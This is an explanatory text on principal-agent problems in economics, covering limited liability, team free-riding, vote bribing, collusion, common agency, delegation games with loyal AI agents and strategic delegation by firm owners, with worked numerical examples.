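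This extra payment is called a limited-liability rent. *Bounds on the welfare loss from moral hazard with limited liability* (Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues, 2016) compares the principal to the only buyer in a market, who buys less than the efficient amount because buying more would raise the price. The rent can prevent effort even when the effort would be very productive. In this example, effort is worth its cost if success is worth more than 60, but the principal won't pay for it unless success is worth at least 120.

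Hidden effort alone doesn't cause the loss, as the textbook chapter *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion* emphasises. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, prove that a risk-neutral agent can solve the problem by paying the principal a fixed sum and keeping whatever the project earns. If the agent bought this project for 55, effort would raise the agent's expected revenue by 40 at a cost of 24, so the agent would work. The principal would get 55 and the agent would expect to keep 1. This works because a single agent can keep everything that extra effort earns, which the members of a team can't all do. But the agent would lose the 55 if the project failed, which limited liability rules out.

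A much smaller payment would be enough. If the agent could pay 8 in advance, the principal would get 40 even after offering the 60 bonus, and the agent would still expect 16. If the agent paid more than 8, the principal would strictly prefer to pay for effort. A loan wouldn't help an agent without savings, because the agent would have to repay it from the bonus, which would weaken the incentive to work. In a related model, Sappington's *Limited Liability Contracts* finds that a principal facing a cap on penalties chooses a contract that induces efficient behaviour only in the most productive circumstances.

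Agents who have money may still be reluctant to bear the risk. Harris and Raviv show that when an agent is risk averse and the result depends partly on chance events that the principal can't observe, both parties could gain from a contract based on the agent's effort, if they could both observe it. A fixed price for the project no longer solves the problem, because it leaves all the risk with the agent.

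Balmaceda and colleagues also calculate how large the loss can be with limited liability. Under standard assumptions about how effort affects results, the highest possible total is at most *E* times the equilibrium total, where *E* is the number of effort levels. With two levels the limit is 2, and in the example the ratio is 56/40, or 1.4. If the best result is at most *r* times as likely with the highest effort as with the lowest, the ratio can't exceed 1 + ln *r*, however many levels there are. In the example *r* is 2, so this limit is about 1.7. In their model, the principal pays a bonus only for the best result. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic when results vary continuously, because the best result would almost never happen and the bonus would have to be infinite.

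### Efficient, given what they can enforce

One could argue that the hidden-effort equilibrium is efficient. Harris and Raviv call a contract Pareto-optimal if neither party can gain without the other losing, "given the availability of information". Paying no bonus meets this standard. A bonus below 60 doesn't buy any effort, so it only moves money from the principal to the agent, and a bonus of 60 or more leaves the principal with at most 32. No enforceable contract helps the agent without hurting the principal. Economists call such an outcome constrained efficient, or second best.

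The reply is correct, but the total could still be higher. The 60 bonus is also enforceable, and it produces a total of 56 rather than 40. It isn't a Pareto improvement, because it costs the principal 8 and the agent has no money to compensate the principal.

By the same reasoning, the equilibrium of the trust game would count as efficient. If nothing can bind the agent, the only available outcomes are no delegation and abused delegation, and neither is better for both players. Extended to every game, this argument would make every unique equilibrium efficient, because the players' incentives rule out everything else. It is more useful to ask how hard it would be to supply the missing commitment. A principal whose agent has abused their trust knows it and may be able to prove it. An employer who inspects too rarely needs only a way to bind itself to a schedule. But when effort is hidden,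 no court could tell whether an agent had kept a promise to work, so a better-written promise won't achieve the first best. Comparing the equilibrium with the first best then measures the loss from the missing information.

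## What goes wrong with several agents, or several principals sharing one?

A single agent with enough money can solve the problem of hidden effort by buying the project and keeping whatever it earns. Two agents can't both do this, because each extra dollar of revenue can go to only one of them. A principal with several agents therefore faces conflicts among them, and some principals profit from those conflicts. When several principals share one agent, the conflict is over who pays to motivate it.

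### A team that divides its output

Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analyses workers who free-ride on each other's effort. Suppose two workers exert efforts *e*₁ and *e*₂, produce *e*₁ + *e*₂ and split it equally. An effort of *e* costs a worker *e*²/2. The first worker's payoff is (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2 − *e*₁²/2, which is highest at *e*₁ = 0.5 whatever the other worker does, so an effort of 0.5 is each worker's dominant strategy. Together they produce 1, and each gets 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. If both exerted 1, they would produce 2, and each would get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

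The loss grows with the size of the team. With ten workers, each keeps a tenth of what they add and exerts only 0.1 units of effort. Each then gets 0.095, although they could still get 0.5 if everyone exerted 1.

Dividing the output differently doesn't solve the problem. *Moral hazard in teams*, Border's notes on Holmstrom's model, defines a sharing rule as a formula that sets each worker's pay according to total output. The rule balances the budget if the payments always add up to exactly what the team produced. Holmstrom's theorem is that if the most valuable outcome requires effort from everyone, no budget-balancing rule makes that outcome an equilibrium. For smooth rules, this follows from looking at a small increase in effort. At the efficient outcome, a little more effort costs each worker as much as it adds to output, so a worker will put in that much effort only if they keep the whole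 addition. But the workers' shares of any addition sum to 1, so at most one of them can keep all of it.

Iwata shows in *Team production and constant share* that budget-balancing rules can't produce a higher joint profit than fixed percentages. If the two workers in the example get fractions *s* and 1 − *s* of the output, they exert efforts of *s* and 1 − *s*, so they always produce 1 in total. An equal split minimises their combined cost and gives a joint profit of 0.75, the most they can earn under any budget-balancing rule. The efficient joint profit is 1.

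The theorem applies when pay can depend only on output. *How to share it out* (2017) describes a rule that pays out everything the team produces and still induces efficient effort, but the contract must be able to base pay on a ranking of the workers' efforts. The workers then compete for larger shares.

Holmstrom's remedy is to stop balancing the budget by bringing in an outsider. Suppose the workers split the output if it reaches 2, and the outsider keeps it all otherwise. A worker who expects the other to exert 1 gets 0.5 by doing the same and at most 0 by doing less, so the efficient outcome is now an equilibrium. But a worker who expects the other to do nothing would have to exert 2 to reach the target, at a cost of 2 for a share worth 1. It is therefore also an equilibrium for both workers to do nothing, which leaves them with 0 each, less than the 0.375 they got by simply splitting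 the output. The remedy removes the original inefficient equilibrium and adds a worse one, but it also adds an efficient one that the workers can coordinate on.

The wiki page *Holmstrom (1999)* gives a gentler rule: each worker is paid 1 if output is 2, and each worker's pay falls by the full amount of any shortfall. A worker whose slacking lowers output by 0.1 then loses 0.1 rather than 0.05. Exerting 1 is each worker's best response to any effort up to 1 by the other, and both exerting 1 is the only equilibrium. If the team produced nothing, each worker would owe the outsider 1. If the workers have no money and their pay cannot fall below zero, no effort by either worker is again an equilibrium.

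Under both rules, the outsider also benefits if the team fails. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the outsider could pay one worker slightly more than 1 to make the team fall just short of the target, and then keep almost 2. Holmstrom nevertheless argues that because someone must run such schemes, firms with partly separate owners have an advantage over partnerships that share everything among the workers.

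Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that Holmstrom's remedy doesn't generally work when workers dislike risk. But their dislike of risk makes another remedy possible, Rasmusen's "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of the workers when output is low. The spared worker can receive the fines, so the money can stay within the team, and workers still fear the punishment because they don't know who will be spared.

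### Buying a committee's votes for almost nothing

A principal can also create a dilemma among agents and profit from it, unlike Holmstrom's outsider, who is supposed to help the team. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows how an outsider can control a committee's decision at almost no cost. In the 2004 draft, the outsider is a property developer who wants three neighbours to vote to sell their shared green space for very little.

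Suppose a proposal needs two votes from a three-member committee, and each member loses 10 if it passes. The outsider promises to pay each member who votes yes 11 if that vote is decisive and 1 if it isn't. A yes vote is decisive if the proposal passes but would have failed without it. The table shows one member's payoff.

| Yes votes from the other two | Vote yes | Vote no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
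| 1 | −10 + 11 = 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −10 + 1 = −9 | −10 |

Voting yes gives the member 1 more in every row, so it is a dominant strategy. All three vote yes and the proposal passes. No single vote was decisive, so the outsider pays each member only 1, or 3 in total. Each member ends up with −9, but would have had 0 if all three had voted no. The outsider could offer a cent instead of 1 and pay almost nothing.

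Without the outsider's offer, voting no is the safest choice for every member. Unanimous approval is already one of five pure equilibria, because no member can change the result alone, but the proposal fails in the other four. The offer leaves unanimous approval as the only equilibrium. Dal Bó notes that talking doesn't help the members, just as it doesn't help the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

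The scheme works for a committee of any size under any voting rule short of unanimity. If the proposal needed all three votes, every vote for a successful proposal would be decisive and the outsider would owe 33. An individual who made the decision alone would also demand full compensation. Dividing a decision among several people can therefore make it cheaper to buy.

Dal Bó suggests this may help explain why some interest groups seem to get political favours worth far more than they spend. He cites American data in which the average ratio of benefits to spending is around 10,000. The ratio is weak evidence for the mechanism, because it would also be high if politicians had granted most of the favours for other reasons.

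*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* considers simpler bribes that don't depend on whether a vote is decisive. It finds that bribing more members than the outsider needs can still lower the price, because each member is then less likely to be decisive and so will accept less. The paper relates this to the union leader Jimmy Hoffa's attempts to bribe jurors. According to a witness, he tried to persuade jurors that he had already bought the others.

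Several features of real committees make the scheme more expensive. Dal Bó finds that if the outsider can reward only a yes vote or only the final decision, she has to compensate two members fully, at a cost of about 20. A secret ballot can have the same effect because it prevents her from seeing who voted yes. But it also hides members' votes from the people they represent. If each member who votes yes in public loses support worth an additional 30, the outsider has to pay about 80. She has to pay the same under a secret ballot if all three members lose their seats when the proposal passes. Dal Bó argues that public votes then have the advantage of letting constituents replace only the members who voted the wrong way.

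### Is the outcome still inefficient if the outsider counts?

The vote is Pareto-inefficient for the committee, but the outsider gains from it. Suppose she gains 12 when the proposal passes and has 9 left after paying the members. The members could offer her 4 each to drop the proposal. She would get 12 instead of 9, and each of them would lose 4 instead of 9. If such a payment is feasible, the outcome of the vote is therefore inefficient even with the outsider counted.

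If she gains 40 instead, she keeps 37, and the members would pay at most 27 to avoid their losses. They can't make an offer she would accept, so the outcome is efficient, even though nobody compensates the members for their losses. The threshold for efficiency is a gain of 30, the members' combined loss. Dal Bó uses the same threshold because he defines efficiency by the total payoff. If the members can't pay the outsider at all, the outcome is Pareto-efficient at any gain above 3, because every alternative leaves her worse off.

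In *Contracting with Externalities*, Segal (1999) explains this kind of inefficiency more generally by studying a principal who makes deals with many agents when each deal affects the other agents. If everyone can see the offers, the inefficiency comes from the deals' effect on agents who refuse them. In the committee, a member who refuses still loses 10 when the others vote yes, so the outsider doesn't have to compensate anyone for that loss.

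If the offers are private, deals can be inefficient even when an agent who refuses is unaffected by the others' deals. Suppose a patent holder can license an invention to two rival shops. A licence is worth 10 to a shop if its rival has none and 4 if both have one, and a shop without a licence gets 0 either way. If she could commit publicly to selling one licence, she could charge 10. But if the shops can't see each other's contracts, she would gain by secretly selling the second shop a licence for 4. Each shop foresees this and pays only 4, so she earns 8 and the shops gain nothing, whereas a single licence would have created a total gain of 10.

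A principal may also win over one agent to weaken the others, a strategy called divide and conquer. Suppose a monopolist wants two customers to sign exclusive contracts. A rival will enter the market only if neither signs, and its lower prices would then be worth 10 to each customer. The monopolist offers the first customer 11 and the second 1. The first customer signs regardless of what the second does, because 11 is more than the rival's lower prices would be worth. The rival then stays out, so the second customer signs for 1. This is the only equilibrium, and it costs the monopolist 12. The customers' total falls from 20 to 12, but the first customer gains 1, so the result isn't Pareto-inefficient for the customers unless they can compensate each other. In Dal Bó's scheme, every agent loses because the outsider never has to pay the large reward.

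Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, asks what changes if the principal can't choose which equilibrium the agents play or can't offer them different contracts. In the example, offering each customer 1 would be enough if each expected the other to sign, but both refusing would also be an equilibrium. To make signing the only equilibrium, the monopolist has to pay one customer 11. If the law required equal offers, she would have to pay each customer 11, or 22 in total, which is more than the customers lose.

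### Agents who make side agreements

These schemes assume that the agents can't make binding agreements with each other. Suppose the committee members agree in advance that anyone who votes yes will pay the others 2. Voting yes now costs a member 1 more than it earns, so voting no is dominant. The outsider could respond with higher offers, but the members could also set a larger fine. Dal Bó suggests that political parties may protect legislators by enforcing such deals among them.

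The same ability can hurt a principal who relies on agents to report on each other. In *Decentralization and Collusion*, Baliga and Sjöström (1998) consider an architect who draws up plans and a builder who carries them out. The builder can tell from the plans whether the architect worked hard, but nobody else can observe the builder's effort. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, and neither agent has any money to lose.

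Suppose effort costs each agent 8. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.6 if only the builder works, 0.4 if only the architect works and 0.2 if neither does. The builder's effort always adds 0.4 to the probability of success, so the builder will work only if paid at least 20 for a success. If the principal could rely on the builder's reports, she could pay the architect 10 when the project succeeds and the builder reports that the architect worked. The architect would expect 8 from working, just enough to cover the effort. The two payments together would cost the principal 24 on average.

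The report doesn't affect the builder's wage, so the builder has no reason to lie, but a small bribe can buy a false report. Suppose the architect shirks and promises the builder 8 of the 10 if the project succeeds and the builder reports hard work. The builder still works, and expects 0.6 × 28 − 8, or 8.8. If the builder reported the shirking, the builder would expect only 0.6 × 20 − 8, or 4, and even with a hard-working architect the builder would expect only 8. The architect expects 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, instead of 0. Both agents gain, but the project is less likely to succeed.

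Baliga and Sjöström's solution is to give one agent the whole payment and let that agent hire the other. In the example, the principal can pay the builder 40 for a success. The builder can then pay the architect 10 for a success if the plans are good, and be at least as well off as if he paid nothing and worked with bad plans. The table shows the principal's average cost of getting both agents to work.

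| Arrangement | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| She can observe and enforce both efforts | 16 |
| The builder reports honestly | 24 |
| The builder hires the architect | 32 |
| She pays each agent separately, without reports | 48 |

Collusion therefore raises her cost from 24 to 32, but she is still better off than if the agents couldn't monitor or make deals with each other. Baliga and Sjöström prove that when agents can collude, no scheme of public reports does better than this kind of delegation. If good plans make the builder's effort much more productive, it can be better to put the architect in charge instead of the builder. Paying the architect then creates a reason to draw good plans, because the builder will work for less.

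Keeping reports secret is another defence, because an agent won't pay the other for a favourable report if they can't check that it was made. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of senior academics who write confidentially to a dean about a colleague's tenure. But secrecy fails if the principal can also collude, because she would persuade the agent to send whichever report saves her the most in wages.

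### Several principals who share an agent

Prat and Rustichini observe that economists extended the model of one principal and one agent in two directions: to one principal with many agents, as in Segal's work, and to many principals with one agent, which is called common agency. In *Common Agency* (1986), Bernheim and Whinston give the examples of a company taxed by both state and federal governments, and a brand manager who answers to both the marketing and finance departments.

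Suppose the agent's effort *e* produces a result equal to *e* plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The principals can see the result but not the effort, and each unit of the result is worth *b* to them in total. They pay the agent a fixed amount plus *s*, the slope of the incentive, for each unit. Effort costs the agent *ke*²/2, so the cost rises faster when *k* is higher. The agent also dislikes uncertain pay, which lowers the agent's payoff by *rs*²σ²/2, where *r* measures risk aversion.

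Another unit of effort earns the agent *s* on average and costs *ke*, so the agent chooses *e* = *s*/*k*. The total surplus is the value of the result minus the costs of effort and risk:

*bs*/*k* − *s*²/(2*k*) − *rs*²σ²/2

The fixed payment only determines how the parties share this surplus. If the principals act together, they choose the slope at which the derivative is zero. Multiplied by *k*, this condition is *b* − *s* − *rkσ*²*s* = 0, which gives:

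*s* = *b*/(1 + *rkσ*²)

Now suppose there are *n* principals who act separately. Principal *i* values each unit at *b*ᵢ and offers a slope of *s*ᵢ, and the agent responds to the sum of the slopes, *s*. A principal who raises the slope slightly gains *b*ᵢ from each extra unit but has to pay *s*ᵢ for it. The agent also bears more risk, and since the other principals' offers are fixed, principal *i* has to compensate the agent for all of it. On the same scale as before, this costs *rkσ*²*s*. Each principal therefore stops where *b*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ + *rkσ*²*s*. Adding up these conditions for all *n* principals gives *b* = *s* + *nrkσ*²*s*, or:

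*s* = *b*/(1 + *nrkσ*²)

Each principal weighs the full cost of the agent's risk against only their own part of the benefit, so that cost now counts *n* times. Avinash Dixit showed in 1996 that separate principals offer weaker incentives in a model of this kind. The table gives the results when *b*, *k* and *rkσ*² all equal 1.

| Number of separate principals | Slope and effort | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
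| 1, or any number acting together | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Four principals who act separately lose 0.09 of the 0.25 they could get by cooperating. The agent is no better off than in other work in either case, so the principals bear the whole loss and could all gain by cooperating. Cooperation would still fall short of the first best. If the principals could observe effort, they would pay a fixed wage for an effort of 1, and the surplus would be 0.5.

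The lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009) reach the same formula in a model where each principal wants a different result from the agent, as when two professors share a research assistant. With two principals and the numbers above, each pays the agent 2/3 for every unit of the result they want and deducts 1/3 for every unit of the result the other wants. The deduction discourages the agent from working for the other principal, which reduces the agent's effort and risk and allows a lower fixed payment. The agent's total pay therefore rises by only 1/3 for each unit of either result.

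If neither principal could see or reward the result the other wants, neither could make these deductions, and the slope would return to 0.5. *Incentives for Effort* cautions that this separation is hard to achieve in politics, where the public, the courts and the media can all see much of what an official does.

Bernheim and Whinston study common agency without requiring contracts to be linear. They find that separate principals still induce the equilibrium action at the lowest possible total cost, so the inefficiency lies in which action they induce. When the agent's choices vary smoothly, separate principals do as well as united ones only if united principals could achieve the first best. The formulas are consistent with this for a risk-neutral agent, because when *r* is 0 the slope is *b* however many principals there are.

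The inefficient equilibrium isn't strictly unique. Bernheim and Whinston point out that there is always another in which the agent works for nobody, because the other principals offer so little that no principal wants to make up the difference. When the agent works, the principals can still divide the surplus in many ways. The formula gives a single slope only for linear contracts that the agent accepts.

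One of their remedies is a risk-neutral intermediary. Each principal pays the intermediary according to the results, and only the intermediary pays the agent. Since the intermediary needs no compensation for risk, the principals' separate offers add up to a slope of *b*. The intermediary then has the same incentives as the principals together, and offers the agent a slope of 0.5 in the example. But this works only if the principals can't also deal with the agent directly. Otherwise, each has a reason to bypass the intermediary, and the slope falls again.

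## Does a perfectly loyal agent solve the problem?

In the models so far, agents have had interests of their own, such as avoiding effort or collecting bribes. An obvious remedy is an agent who wants exactly what its principal wants. Sourbut and colleagues ask how far this would help in their delegation games, where several principals have one agent each and only the agents act. The model is mainly about machines that act for people. They observe that most research is about either one machine's loyalty to one person or cooperation among machines with the same goal.

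### Two cars and their passengers

Loyalty can make a large difference. In the example of two self-driving cars, each car prefers the autobahn whatever the other does, but the passengers, Clara and David, have different tastes. Each pair of payoffs lists Clara's side first.

| Clara's car | David's car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
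| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Both cars take the autobahn, so Clara gets 2 and David gets 3. If Clara's car took the beachfront instead, both passengers would get the most they could ever get, and their average would be 5 rather than 2.5. Loyal cars could fix this. Clara never loses by taking the beachfront, and David never loses by taking the autobahn, so cars that shared their preferences would have no reason to leave the best outcome. (The reverse arrangement is also an equilibrium, but only because Clara and David would each be indifferent to switching.)

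If the passengers wanted exactly what the cars want, both cars would be perfectly loyal, but they would still crowd onto the autobahn and average 3 when they could have averaged 4. Sourbut and colleagues call it a control problem when an agent doesn't act as its principal would like, and a cooperation problem when the agents work badly together. Either problem can come from alignment (what the parties want) or capability (how well they pursue it), which gives four things to measure, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

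### Four scores

Individual alignment is the similarity between an agent's preferences and its principal's. Raw payoffs can't be compared directly, because doubling them all or adding 10 to each changes the numbers without changing any preference. We therefore subtract a central value from each payoff and divide by a measure of their overall size. If *p* and *a* are the rescaled payoffs of the principal and the agent, and ‖*p* − *a*‖ is the distance between them, then:

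IA = 1 − ‖*p* − *a*‖/2

The score is 1 if the preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. For the cars, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the midpoint of each player's payoffs and divide by the largest result. In table order, Clara's payoffs become −1, 0, 1 and 0, and her car's become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1. The distance between them is the largest gap in any row, which is 4/3, so her car scores 1/3. David's car scores 5/6. This distance is easy to calculate, but preferences that aren't quite opposite can also score 0. The simulations avoid this problem by using ordinary straight-line distance.

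Individual capability measures how close an agent comes to a best response. If David's car is on the autobahn, Clara's car gets 3 by taking the autobahn too and 2 by taking the beachfront. If her car takes the autobahn 70% of the time, it averages 2.7, which is 70% of the way from its worst available payoff to its best, so its individual capability is 0.7. Formally, IC = 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is the share of that range the agent fails to capture.

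Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary agent who cares only about the group's total. If *t* stands for that imaginary agent's rescaled payoffs, then:

CA = 1 − Σ*wᵢ*‖*t* − *aᵢ*‖

The weight *wᵢ* is larger for agents whose original payoffs vary more, and the weights add up to 1. The two cars have equal weights, so *t* is the average of their rescaled payoffs, which is 0, 1/3, 1/3 and −1 in the four rows. Each car's rescaled payoff differs from *t* by at most 2/3 in any row, so their collective alignment is 1/3.

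Collective capability is what the agents achieve together beyond what they would get by each looking after itself. Let *B* be the best average payoff the agents could reach, *N* their average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and *L* the lowest average that their individual mistakes could lead to. Agents with collective capability CC get an average of at least:

*L* + CC × (*B* − *N*)

For cars that make no mistakes, *L* and *N* are both 3 and *B* is 4. The cars average 0 if they both take the autobahn and 1 if they split up, whichever of them takes the beachfront. But their passengers average 5 if Clara's car takes it and only 3 if David's does. Perfect cooperation between disloyal agents is therefore not enough either.

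### Loyal agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Sourbut and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma to show how badly loyal agents can do. Each principal gets 0.99 if both agents cooperate and 0.01 if both defect. If only one agent defects, its principal gets 1 and the other principal gets 0. Each agent shares its principal's preferences and always plays a best response, so individual alignment and individual capability are both 1.

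Because the agents rank every outcome as their principals do, the agents' game has the same equilibria as the principals'. As in any Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to defect, so each principal gets 0.01 instead of the 0.99 they would get if both cooperated. Since payoffs run from 0 to 1, each principal loses 98% of the range. Replacing 0.99 and 0.01 with 1 − *x*/2 and *x*/2 makes the loss 1 − *x*, which approaches the whole range as *x* approaches 0.

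A loyal agent defects even though its principal prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The agent can choose only its own move, and its principal is better off if it defects, whatever the other agent does. If the other agent is a loyal defector, a principal who replaced a loyal agent with one that always cooperated would drop from 0.01 to 0. In some games a principal can gain by deliberately choosing a disloyal agent, as owners of rival firms sometimes can, but a principal facing a loyal defector in this game cannot.

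### When the agents want almost the same thing

The agents in that example have quite different goals from each other. Their collective alignment is only about 0.29, measured with the distance used in the simulations. Perhaps loyal agents would do well if their principals' interests were closer together.

The Traveller's Dilemma shows that this isn't enough. The two travellers' payments never differ by more than $4. If the airline allows larger claims, this maximum stays the same while the range of possible payments grows, so the travellers' preferences become more and more alike. But the only equilibrium is still for both to claim $2. The table applies the measures to Basu's version of the game with different claim limits.

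| Highest claim allowed | Collective alignment | Regret as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.33 | 73% |
| $100 | 0.92 | 97% |
| $1,000 | 0.99 | 99.7% |

Sourbut and colleagues prove the general result for a slightly different version of the game, in which collective alignment approaches 1 and the loss approaches the whole range as the number of claims grows. Similar goals don't remove the incentive to claim a dollar less than the other traveller, and that incentive is enough to determine the equilibrium.

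This result is much more fragile than the one for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because near-identical goals lead to near-total loss only if the agents always pursue the last dollar. Suppose the limit is $100 and both agents claim it. Each gets $100, while its best response to the other's claim would have earned $101 and its worst would have earned $4. Each has therefore captured 96/97 of the range between its worst and best payoffs, so agents with an individual capability of 0.99 could reach the best outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is always an agent's worst response, so two cooperating agents would have an individual capability of 0.

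Small mistakes can also do great harm. Suppose each of two agents can do its job well, do it slightly carelessly, or do nothing. An agent that does the job well gets 1 if the other does too, and 0.01 otherwise. A careless agent gets 90% of what it would have got by doing the job well, and an agent that does nothing gets 0. The only equilibrium is for both to do the job well and get 1 each. But two careless agents, each with a capability of 0.9, get only 0.009 each, because an agent's carelessness reduces its own payoff by 10% and the other's by 99%.

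### Adding up the losses

Sourbut and colleagues combine these causes in an upper limit on the principals' welfare regret. Suppose there are *n* principals, and let *Mᵢ* and *mᵢ* be the sizes used to rescale the payoffs of principal *i* and its agent. Then:

regret ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ*Mᵢ*(1 − IA*ᵢ*) + *r*(*N* − *L*) + *r*(1 − CC)(*B* − *N*) + *R*

The sum accounts for disloyalty by weighting each agent's misalignment by how much its principal has at stake. The constant *K* depends on how we measure distance. The term with *N* − *L* accounts for individual mistakes, and the term with 1 − CC for missing cooperation. Both are losses to the agents, so the factor *r* converts them into the principals' units. The conversion rate, *Mᵢ*/*mᵢ*, may differ between principal-agent pairs, and *r* lies between the lowest and highest rates. The remainder *R* corrects for these differences. It disappears if all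 the rates are equal, or with a suitable *r* if the agents have identical preferences.

The table gives the limit for the loyal agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma and for the two cars with their original passengers. For the cars, *K* is 1 and *r*, the ratio of the passengers' combined size to the cars' combined size, is 2/3.

| Source of loss | Prisoner's Dilemma | Two cars |
|---|---|---|
| Disloyalty | 0 | 2.33 |
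| Individual mistakes | 0 | 0 |
| Missing cooperation | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Unequal conversion rates | 0 | 0.67 |
| Upper limit on regret | 0.98 | 3.67 |
| Actual regret | 0.98 | 2.5 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the limit equals the actual loss and attributes all of it to missing cooperation. In the car example, the limit doesn't help predict the loss, because the passengers' regret can't exceed 3.5 even in the worst outcome. The formula is more useful for identifying which failures can cause a loss than for predicting its size.

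Collective alignment enters this formula only through the remainder. It mainly affects how good the best outcome can be. If each car could have the autobahn to itself, the cars would average 6, but the best average they can reach is 4. A separate formula limits this gap to at most *K* × (the average of the *mᵢ*) × (1 − CA). For the cars, this limit is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the size of the gap.

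### Simulated games

Sourbut and colleagues also tested the formulas on random games. They drew the principals' payoffs from a normal distribution, then adjusted these and the agents' payoffs to produce the chosen alignment scores. In the main test they fixed three of the four scores at 0.9 and varied the fourth, generating 25 games with about ten outcomes each for every value of the fourth score. They then found the outcomes that gave the agents as much as their capability scores implied, and averaged the principals' payoffs over those outcomes.

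The principals did better as each score rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the paper attributes to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes and with the other scores fixed anywhere from 0 to 1, but the limits were looser in larger games and when the fixed scores were low. In another 100,000 simulated games, some with unequal conversion rates, principals could lose even when their agents were perfectly loyal and had achieved the agents' own highest total.

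These simulations check the algebra and give a sense of typical sizes. They aren't evidence of how real programs would behave, because the scores determine which outcomes count and the agents make no decisions. The payoffs are also random, whereas people who share a road or a market face conflicts with a definite structure.

### What collective capability stands for

In a "true" Prisoner's Dilemma, the only thing to do is defect, as Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Agents with better cooperative abilities wouldn't be facing that game to begin with. So although the formula might seem to offer more collective capability as a simple cure, the term stands for anything that would change the game, including commitments, communication, norms and institutions. The score measures how much these achieve, but not how they work.

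The definitions conflict if applied literally. If both agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma have an individual capability of 1, each plays a best response to the other, so both defect and their collective capability must be 0. The conflict disappears if individual capability describes how agents play when each acts alone, and collective capability describes what they achieve when they act together. The paper's method for estimating the scores relies on data from both situations.

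This makes collective capability hard to test in advance. A principal who studies only her own agent may learn that it is loyal and competent, but not how well it will work with strangers' agents. When Sourbut and colleagues tried to estimate the scores from limited samples of 100 random games, they found alignment far easier to infer than capability.

They conclude that solving all four problems is, in general, necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. The sufficiency is partly true by definition, since agents with perfect individual and collective capability are defined as those who reach their highest possible total. The examples of loyal agents who fail are more informative, because they show that improving loyalty and individual judgement may not reduce the loss at all.

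### Why perfect scores don't guarantee the highest total

Sourbut and colleagues prove that when perfectly loyal agents cooperate perfectly, the outcome is Pareto-optimal for the principals, though it may not give them the highest total payoff. Suppose another outcome were better for one principal and no worse for the rest. Loyal agents rank outcomes as their principals do, so that outcome would raise the agents' total payoff. But the agents have already reached their highest total, so no such outcome exists.

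However, the agents' total may not give each principal the same weight. Suppose Clara and David now have loyal agents who can agree on one of two deals. Deal X gives Clara 8 and David 1, while deal Y gives them 6 each. David's agent has the same payoffs as David, but Clara's agent has payoffs three times as large as hers. Clara's agent is still perfectly loyal, because tripling its payoffs doesn't change how it ranks anything. The agents' total is 24 + 1 = 25 for deal X and 18 + 6 = 24 for deal Y, so they choose X. Clara and David get 9 between them when they could have had 12. The outcome is still Pareto-optimal, because Y would leave Clara worse off.

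If the conversion rates were equal, the agents would choose the deal with the highest total for their principals. Equal rates have no obvious meaning for a program, though, because it may have no welfare to add up. Sourbut and colleagues suggest treating the weights as describing whom the agents' cooperation favours. The weights might come from the principals' instructions or from the rates at which the agents can exchange one good for another, and nothing ensures that they are fair. In this example, the principals could correct the result if David paid Clara 3 to accept deal Y, which would leave her with 9 instead of 8 and him with 3 instead of 1.

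## Why do owners give managers goals that lower every owner's profit?

A principal can sometimes earn more by using an agent whose goals differ from the principal's own. If rivals can see what the agent wants, they adjust their own behaviour, and that adjustment can be worth more to the principal than the agent's loyalty would be. Economists call the deliberate use of such agents strategic delegation. It can help a firm's owner when rivals don't use it. But when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner has a reason to use it, and similar firms all earn less than if none had.

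### Agents who would carry out a threat

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) studied how people can gain by limiting their own freedom to act, for example by handing a decision to someone with different motives. A motorist who threatens to sue after an accident is less convincing than an insurance company, because the company has to protect its reputation in later cases. A harsher example is the use of "thugs and sadists" to collect extortion money or guard prisoners, since they would carry out violence that their employer might shrink from once a threat had failed.

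Schelling also gives a numerical example in which Column moves first and Row responds. Each cell lists the payoffs of Row, Column and a third person who initially has no say.

| | Column chooses left | Column chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Down | 0, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 0 |

Row would respond to left with up and to right with down. Column foresees this and chooses right, so Row gets 1 and Column gets 5. The third person prefers up whether Column chooses left or right. If Row irrevocably hands the move to the third person, Column can get only 2 by choosing right, so Column chooses left and Row gets 5. Even if the third person's payoff of 2 came out of Row's 5, Row would keep 3.

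Meccheri and Fanti (2012) trace the study of delegation in firms to Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who drew attention in 1932 to the separation of ownership and control in large companies. In 1958 William Baumol suggested that firms might maximise sales rather than profit. One explanation is that owners can't fully control their managers. In the 1980s several economists suggested another explanation, that owners might want their managers to care about sales.

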